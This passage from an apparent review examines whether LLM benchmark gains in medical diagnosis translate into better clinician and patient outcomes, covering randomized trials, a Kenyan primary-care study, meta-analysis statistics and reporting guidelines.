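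The trial also recorded harm. Among clinicians who gave their own answer before seeing the model's, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 percent of cases and fell in 8 percent. The clinicians' diagnoses also influenced the model, even though it was instructed to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model listed all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had received them beforehand and 3 percent of the time when it had answered first. A model's answers may therefore be less independent, and less accurate, in use than in a test.

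The format of an LLM's advice can matter as much as its content. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 physicians to diagnose radiology cases without an LLM or with one of three kinds of output. Accuracy rose by about 12 points with step-by-step reasoning, 5.0 points (interval −1.8 to 11.8) with a standard answer, and 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) with a list of possible diagnoses. The exact differences are uncertain because each group had only 23 to 30 physicians.

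Another GPT-4 trial tested care decisions rather than diagnosis. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians answered questions about five cases. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that those given GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (interval 2.7 to 10.2) but took about two minutes longer per case.

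### Time, confidence and false reliance

Prof. Valmed saved physicians time in the ALLIANCE trial. They took an average of 94 seconds per case with the software and 206 seconds with their usual resources, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026). This could be useful if accuracy stays the same. But the trial used only three cases, all from published reports of rheumatic diseases, and about three quarters of the physicians were not rheumatologists, so it cannot show how the software affects accuracy across rheumatology.

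The researchers also tested the software alone, and its first choice was right 33.3 percent of the time, the same as for the physicians who used it. The result therefore does not show that a more accurate product would fail to help. It also differs from the result of Goh and colleagues, whose physicians did not benefit from a model that outperformed them.

Physicians in both groups were more confident than their results justified, even before they consulted anything. Among those assigned to the software, average confidence was 39 percent before they used it, and 22 percent of their first choices were right. Afterwards, average confidence was 57 percent, and 33 percent of first choices were right. The control group showed the same pattern, and Yesil Science reports no significant difference in confidence between the groups. The researchers also found signs that physicians relied on the software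 too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports that such reliance can occur even when average accuracy improves.

Using an LLM can improve diagnostic accuracy without saving time. In a trial reported in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), students with an LLM were more accurate than both students without one and the model alone, but they took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for students without one.

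### How much of a system's lead reaches its users

The table compares each LLM's lead over people using conventional resources with the gain people made by using the LLM, both in percentage points. The AMIE row covers the 302 difficult journal cases described earlier. Clinicians' lists contained the correct diagnosis in 51.7 percent of those cases when they used AMIE and 44.4 percent when they used search engines and other standard resources.

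| Trial | Lead of the LLM alone | Gain for its users |
|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 16 | 2 |
| Everett and colleagues, model's answer first | 12 | 10 |
| Everett and colleagues, model's answer second | 12 | 7 |
| LLM-trained physicians in Pakistan | 39 | 28 |
| AMIE | 15 | 7 |
| ALLIANCE | −2 | −2 |

Where the LLM was ahead, its users gained between about one eighth and four fifths of its lead. These shares are rough because the rows use different cases and scores, and some of the gains are uncertain. Still, they show that two models with similar leads can help their users by very different amounts.

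A meta-analysis, which pools results from many studies, puts the typical gain near the low end. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) originally combined 15 studies with 498 physicians and found a gain of 0.20 (interval 0.12 to 0.29). This figure is Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. The updated version, which covers 42 studies published up to June 2026, found a gain of 0.22 (interval 0.18 to 0.27), according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026).

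A gain of 0.22 standard deviations is about 4 percentage points if the standard deviation is 16 points, as Goh and colleagues assumed when planning their trial, and about 5 if it is 24. The narrow interval is for the average across studies, and the next trial's result could fall outside it because the benefit varied considerably between specialties and models. Most of the studies were preprints or took place in simulated settings, so the average may not apply to a busy clinic.

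A gain this small is also difficult to detect. Chen and colleagues calculated that their randomized trial of physicians using RaDaR, the rare-disease model, needed 35 physicians per group to detect a 16-point difference, assuming a standard deviation of 24 points. By the same calculation, detecting a gain of 0.22 standard deviations would take about 320 per group. A trial with 50 or 80 physicians will therefore often find no significant difference even if the LLM helps.

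### Members of the public

Patients who consult a chatbot have less medical knowledge than clinicians do for judging its answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical situations. Participants had to name relevant conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any method they would normally use at home, which was usually an internet search.

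When given the full written scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 percent. Compared with these users, the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (interval 1.45 to 2.13) and chose the right course of action about as often.

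The 60-point gap in identifying conditions may be somewhat inflated. One match was enough for a correct answer, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so longer lists would have given the models an advantage. The choice of action had only one right answer, so its 12-point gap is a more cautious estimate of how much worse participants did than the models.

The transcripts show where the information got lost. The table gives the share of cases in which each model named a relevant condition, first alone and then in conversation with a participant. The last column gives the 95 percent interval for the average number of relevant conditions in participants' final answers.

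| Group | Model alone | Model in conversation | Relevant conditions in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control group | | | 0.55–0.67 |

The models lost accuracy in conversation partly because participants left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In only 7 of those did the participant add more later. Small differences in wording could also change a model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar messages, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

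Participants failed to use much of what the models told them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 percent were correct, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The models' ranking also changed. Command R+ was the weakest when tested alone and named relevant conditions most often in conversation, but its users listed the fewest relevant conditions in their answers. The differences between models in conversation are within the margin of error, but the results do not support choosing a chatbot by its accuracy when tested alone.

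Common substitutes for testing with people did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and found that a model could score above 80 percent on them while its users scored below 20 percent. They also replaced participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7 percent of cases, and the scenarios that were hard for them were not the ones that were hard for people. This is a reason for caution about any diagnostic system tested only on simulated patients.

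The participants were not ill, so they had less reason to be careful than somebody with a severe headache. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with people to find out whether that closes the gap.

### Clinics in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma treat patients. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Penda's AI Consult software uses GPT-4o to check the notes officers type during a visit and warn them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) explains that Penda had used an earlier version and redesigned it to intervene at important decisions without showing too many alerts.

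A 2025 study by Penda and OpenAI covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics and measured the quality of clinicians' decisions. OpenAI reports that clinicians with AI Consult, which uses the company's own model, made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without. These are relative reductions, so the benefit to patients depends on how common errors were. If half of visits had an error, a 16 percent reduction would prevent 8 errors per 100 visits, but if only 5 percent did, it would prevent fewer than one.

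In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They assigned officers instead of patients because an officer could not realistically switch between the two ways of working without one affecting the other.

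The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI Consult (interval from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher), but the difference was not statistically significant.

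The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the share of patients with AI Consult varied widely between clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without, while another had 90 with and 585 without. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics.

The researchers estimated 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more, so a modest benefit remains possible. Treatment failed for only about 2 percent of patients, so even an improvement in diagnosis could prevent few failures. A two-week outcome can also miss important diagnoses. Michigan Public describes a clinical officer who found an infant's heart defect with help from AI Consult. The officer believes she would otherwise have missed it, but the child might have had no treatment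 failure within 14 days with or without the diagnosis.

The evidence on diagnosis is mixed. Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that they considered the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult as without it (interval 1.28 to 2.36). Since the software checks the notes, some of this gain may reflect better documentation rather than more correct diagnoses. Officers with AI Consult did not diagnose significantly more high blood pressure in adults or malnutrition in children. They identified slightly fewer patients at risk of diabetes, 50 percent compared with 54 percent without it.

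Officers often did not fully follow good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92 percent of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel considered 71.6 percent of their decisions about the advice unjustified. More accurate advice would have limited effect in these clinics unless officers also followed more of it.

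### Whether benchmark gains have predicted gains in care

Benchmark gains have so far been a poor guide to gains in care. Physicians often do somewhat better when they use an LLM that outperforms physicians on written cases, but the size of the LLM's lead does not show how much they will improve. Members of the public did no better when they used models that, tested alone, almost always named a relevant condition. Of the studies above, only the trial by Agweyu and colleagues was designed mainly to measure patients' health, and it found no significant improvement.

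Most of this evidence comes from studies of GPT-4, GPT-4o and other models that newer ones now outperform. Newer models could help more because they make fewer errors, or because developers have learned to present advice better. But they could help little more than the older ones if users still ignore correct suggestions.

Microsoft's DxO, which beat generalists by a wide margin on written cases, has not yet been tested in patient care. The company plans a prospective study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will interact with DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently. It had given no start date by October 24, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*. The study should show how accurate DxO is when patients describe their own symptoms. Because the physicians will work independently,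 the study will not show whether DxO improves their diagnoses or their patients' health.

A direct test would randomly assign clinicians to one of two systems with different benchmark scores but the same interface, then compare their diagnoses and their patients' outcomes. If the higher-scoring system did not lead to better care, its benchmark gain would be of little use to the clinic where it was tested.

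## Reviews of many studies and the standards they apply

A test on 50 or 100 cases leaves a wide margin of error, so reviewers pool the results of many such studies. Pooling gives a more precise average, but the studies differ in their models, cases and scoring rules.

### Pooled accuracy

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) provides an often-cited estimate for LLMs that diagnose alone. It pooled 83 studies published between June 2018 and June 2024 and found an average accuracy of 52.1 percent (95 percent interval 47.0 to 57.1). Of these studies, 54 tested GPT-4, 40 tested GPT-3.5 and only two tested GPT-4o. The tests ranged from 6 to 751 cases. The table shows how much more accurate physicians were than the LLMs, in percentage points.

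| Physicians | Lead over LLMs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.9 | −2.3 to 22.0 |
| Non-experts | 0.6 | −14.5 to 15.7 |
| Experts | 15.8 | 4.4 to 27.1 |

Takita and colleagues classed trainees and residents as non-experts and all other physicians as experts. AI's 15.8-point deficit is therefore relative to fully trained physicians, who were not necessarily specialists in the disease. The near-tie between AI and non-experts is weak evidence that they are equally accurate, since the interval includes a lead of about 15 points for either side.

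Only 17 of the 83 studies tested physicians. The review compares pooled accuracies and adjusts for differences such as medical specialty and type of task, so many of the LLMs and physicians in the comparison never diagnosed the same cases. For example, it ranks the medical model Med-42 significantly below expert physicians, although the only study of Med-42 included no physicians. Direct comparisons are also rare in *Artificial intelligence for early diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment* (2026), which covers conventional programs as well as LLMs and found such comparisons in 8 of 71 studies. In one of the eight, GPT-4 was right in 81 percent of cases and three junior neurologists were right in 41 to 49 percent.

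Takita and colleagues judged the studies' quality with PROBAST, a set of questions about whether a study's methods could distort its results. They rated 63 of the 83 studies (76 percent) at high risk of bias, mainly because the test sets were small or because the models might have been trained on the test cases. The results changed little when they analyzed only the 20 low-risk studies.

Shan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, included only studies that compared LLMs with clinicians. They found 30, covering 19 models and 4,762 cases, and rated 20 of the studies at high risk of bias. The LLMs' accuracy on the main diagnosis ranged from 25 to 97.8 percent.

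The two reviews also differed in how they handled studies with multiple results. When a study tested several models, Shan and colleagues recorded only the best model's result, which favors LLMs, but they still concluded that LLMs were less accurate than clinicians. Takita and colleagues averaged the results when a study tried several prompts with one model, so a poor prompt lowered the model's score.

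### Why a pooled average can mislead

Nouri, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of large language models in medical licensing examinations*, pooled 36 studies and found an average accuracy of 72 percent (interval 70 to 75). Single results ranged from 43 to 90 percent. The review reports an I² of 99.99 percent. I² measures heterogeneity, which is variation between results beyond what chance would produce:

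I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

The number of results is k. To calculate Q, reviewers take each result's distance from the pooled average, square it, divide it by the variance expected from chance, and add up the values. If the results differed only by chance, Q would be about k − 1 and I² would be close to zero. If Q is ten times k − 1, I² is 90 percent.

An I² of 99.99 percent means that chance accounts for only one ten-thousandth of the variation, which seems too high a figure for these studies. The review pooled 63 results, and an interval of 70 to 75 percent implies a standard deviation of about 10 points. With that spread, I² would be about 94 percent if every test had 300 questions, and about 99.3 percent if every test had 2,700, the most in any of the studies. The published figure may therefore contain a calculation error, but nearly all the variation still reflects real differences between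 models and exams.

I² does not show how large those differences are. If every test had a million questions, chance would produce almost no variation, and I² could be close to 100 percent even if all the results were within a point of one another. With small tests, I² can be lower even when the results are far apart. Shan and colleagues report an I² of 77 percent for the 18 studies they pooled, lower than in the exam review, but the accuracies in their review still differed greatly.

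A prediction interval is more useful because it gives the range in which the result of a new, similar study would probably fall. For the licensing exams, it would run from roughly 52 to 92 percent. The confidence interval of 70 to 75 percent is much narrower because it describes only the average.

The average also depends on which models researchers tested. Thirty of the 63 results were for GPT-4, which averaged 81 percent, and 23 were for GPT-3.5, which averaged 60 percent. If researchers had tested GPT-3.5 twice as often and each model's accuracy had stayed the same, the pooled figure would have been about 69 percent instead of 72.

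A 2026 review, *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, combined eight studies of depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and suicide risk. GPT-4's pooled sensitivity was 83 percent, with a confidence interval of 38 to 97 percent and a prediction interval of 2 to 100 percent. The pooled figure is therefore of little use in predicting the result of the next study, which could find that GPT-4 misses almost every patient or almost none. The studies also differed in their reference standards, with some using symptom questionnaires and others using psychiatrists' diagnoses.

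Pooling results across studies can even reverse the order of two models. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (2025) reports a pooled accuracy of 64.9 percent for GPT-3.5 and 55.9 percent for the newer GPT-4. This could happen if GPT-4 was tested on harder cases. Suppose GPT-4 is 10 points better than GPT-3.5 on any set of cases. Researchers test GPT-3.5 on three easy sets, where it scores 70 percent, and one hard set, where it scores 30 percent, so its average is 60 percent. They test GPT-4 on one easy set, where it scores 80 percent, and three hard sets, where it scores 40 percent, so its average is only 50 percent.

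Reviewers can adjust for known differences between studies, but only if the papers report them. Takita and colleagues included factors that explained 45.2 percent of the variation between results, but they did not include prompts. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* (2025) criticizes this omission but notes that most of the studies had not reported their prompts in a standard way.

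### How far newer models have moved ahead

The 52.1 percent average is out of date. One of the 83 studies, by Hager and colleagues, tested Llama 2 and related models, and newer systems have done far better on similar patients from the same hospital.

However, comparing a newer model's score with the pooled figure can exaggerate progress. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues tested three models on 272 public quiz cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Claude 3.7 scored 89.0 percent and GPT-4o 88.6 percent. The review by Takita and colleagues had already included GPT-4o, so newer technology cannot explain the whole gap between these scores and the pooled figure. The quiz offered five answers to choose from, whereas 73 of the 83 pooled studies used free-text answers. The models may also have seen some of the quiz cases in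 training.

The quiz study also reports that the physicians' majority vote was right in 46.7 percent of cases. But Sheng and colleagues counted the vote as wrong whenever fewer than half of the respondents chose the correct answer. With five options, an answer can be the most popular with 45 percent of the votes, so the most popular answer was probably correct in more than 46.7 percent of cases. Individual respondents averaged 50.1 percent, which is a fairer baseline for a single physician.

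Progress is uneven across tasks. In *Evaluation of GPT-5 for Esophageal Cancer Staging* (2026), a pilot study of PET scan images, LLMs identified the lymph-node stage correctly in 41 percent of readings, compared with 60 percent for physicians. GPT-5 scored highest among the LLMs on this measure. Staging a known cancer differs from diagnosing one, but the result is a reason not to assume that gains on written cases extend to scans.

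Reviews will continue to lag behind the technology because the studies they pool take time to appear. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* came out in November 2026 but tested models such as GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were already old by then. On 47 hospital admission records, the share of diagnoses that received full marks ranged from 45 to 64 percent across the seven models, a difference that was not statistically significant.

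### An audit of claims to be the best

In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined how often chance could explain a new system's lead over its closest competitor. They reviewed 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image analysis. Some of the papers introduced methods for classification, which assigns an image to a category such as a disease. Others covered segmentation, which outlines an organ or tumor. More than 80 percent of the papers claimed that a new method was the best, but only 13 percent of the classification papers and 10 percent of the segmentation papers tested for statistical significance.

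For each paper with enough information, the researchers estimated the probability that the runner-up was actually at least as good as the winner. For classification, they needed the two accuracies, the number of test images, and the share of images that both methods classified correctly. Papers seldom report that share, so the researchers estimated it by running five image models on 12 other tasks, which gave a median of 67 percent.

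Suppose the winner scores 81 percent on 500 images, the runner-up scores 80 percent, and both are right on 67 percent. The winner alone is then right on 70 images and the runner-up alone on 65. A computer draws many pairs of true success rates that are compatible with these counts, and records how often the runner-up's rate is at least as high as the winner's. Here that probability is about 33 percent. It cannot exceed 50 percent under this method, because the winner scored higher in the test.

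| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with enough information | 43 | 131 |
| Probability above 5% | 86% of papers | 53% of papers |
| Probability above 30% | 58% of papers | 25% of papers |

These figures mean that most papers had too little evidence for their claims, not that 86 percent of the classification claims are false. In the example above, the winner is still twice as likely to be better as not. The evidence was too weak mainly because the gains were tiny. The median lead was 1 percentage point, and the median classification test had 500 images. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that a lead this small needs a test set at least eight times as large. Their conclusions held whether they assumed more overlap between the methods or less.

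The 5 percent threshold is also more lenient than the usual significance test. The imagined 7-point gain on 100 cases would just pass, with a probability of 4.8 percent under the audit's method, although its p-value on McNemar's exact test was 0.14.

The method also applies to LLM diagnosis, where each answer is right or wrong, but the 86 percent figure does not apply. Many developers of LLM systems report leads much larger than 1 point, which are harder to attribute to chance. Two systems built on the same language model may also fail on many of the same cases, which makes a lead more convincing. But LLM studies often use only 50 to 200 cases. To find the actual failure rate, auditors would have to collect the gains, test sizes and overlaps from LLM papers.

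The audit tests only whether chance could explain a gain. A developer whose system beats a badly prompted model by 20 points on 1,000 cases would pass easily, so a pass does not show that the comparison was fair.

### Selective publication

Selective publication occurs when favorable results are more likely to be published than unfavorable ones. Developers may abandon a system that fails to beat its baseline, and journals may prefer papers that report an improvement. The average published gain is then too high, even if every paper is accurate.

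Suppose 100 teams each test a new system that is exactly as good as its baseline. Each team uses 100 cases, and the two systems disagree on 17 of them. By chance, about 17 teams will find the new system ahead by at least 5 percentage points. If only those teams publish, the published gains will average about 6 points, even though the true gain is zero.

Reviewers look for this problem with a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its precision. Results from small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average. If small studies with poor results were never published, one side of the plot is sparse. Egger's test checks for this asymmetry. Takita and colleagues found some evidence of it in their comparison with physicians (p = 0.045), while Nouri and colleagues found none in the exam studies (p = 0.75).

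Neither result establishes whether publication was selective. Small studies may use easier cases, which can also make the plot lopsided. The plot can be symmetrical despite selective publication if both large and small studies with poor results go unpublished. Nouri and colleagues also excluded preprints, where some of the less favorable results may have appeared.

The direction of publication bias may depend on who did the study. Developers have a reason to publish their own system's successes, but independent researchers testing a famous chatbot may find a surprising failure as easy to publish as a success. Selective publication could therefore distort the reported gains of new systems more than the average accuracy of general models.

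### Complete reporting and sound design

Reporting guidelines list the information authors should provide. The STARD 2015 checklist has 30 items, according to *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Predict and Manage Complications in Patients With Multimorbidity* (2025). Authors have to state how they selected patients, established the reference diagnosis and decided on the sample size. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* (2021) explains that STARD 2015 does not address problems specific to AI. Its successor, STARD-AI, appeared in 2025 with additional items for AI systems.

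*Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025) uses TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline for studies of language models. The guideline covers the data, the model and how researchers ran it, the prompts, and whether others can obtain the code.

PROBAST+AI extends PROBAST to AI models and helps readers judge whether a study's participants, input data, outcomes or analysis could bias its results, as *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* (2026) explains. This purpose is easy to confuse with that of a reporting guideline, and *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (2026) lists PROBAST+AI as one.

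The table applies the distinction to five choices that affect diagnostic accuracy.

| Choice | Complete reporting | Sound design |
|---|---|---|
| Case selection | The source of the cases and all exclusions | Cases that resemble the intended patients, including people without the disease |
| Reference standard | Who made the diagnosis and from what information | A reliable diagnosis made without seeing the system's answer |
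| Sample size | The number of cases and the reason for it | Enough cases to detect the smallest gain that matters |
| Baselines | Each baseline's model, prompt, tools and number of attempts | The strongest available alternative, given the same information |
| Model version | The exact version, settings and test dates | A version close to the one people will use |

A paper can meet every requirement in the middle column and none in the right-hand one. Güler and colleagues disclosed that they had manually selected their fracture cases, but their test still lacked healthy hands. Conversely, a well-designed test is hard to repeat if the authors identify the model only as "ChatGPT", because its developer keeps changing the model behind that name.

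Many papers omit such details. Only 18 of the 30 studies reviewed by Shan and colleagues gave the model's version or the date of access, and only three reported the temperature. The nephrology review applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies and found that descriptions of data were frequently incomplete, prompt details were often missing, and few authors shared their code. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about radiology. *Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors* argues that the evidence for many such claims is unconvincing or poorly reported.

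Most of the studies in these reviews appeared before STARD-AI and TRIPOD-LLM, so their omissions do not show that the new guidelines have failed. STARD-AI's effect will depend on whether journals enforce it. Its length may also discourage authors from using it, a concern raised in the appraisal of checklists.

Risk-of-bias ratings also depend on the reviewers' judgment and the tool they use. Takita and colleagues treated unknown training data as a serious problem and rated three quarters of the studies they reviewed at high risk. Nouri and colleagues used a different tool, a modified version of QUADAS-2, and rated most of the exam studies at low risk, although many of the questions were public and could have been in the models' training data. A "low risk" label is therefore informative only if the reviewers say which risks they considered.
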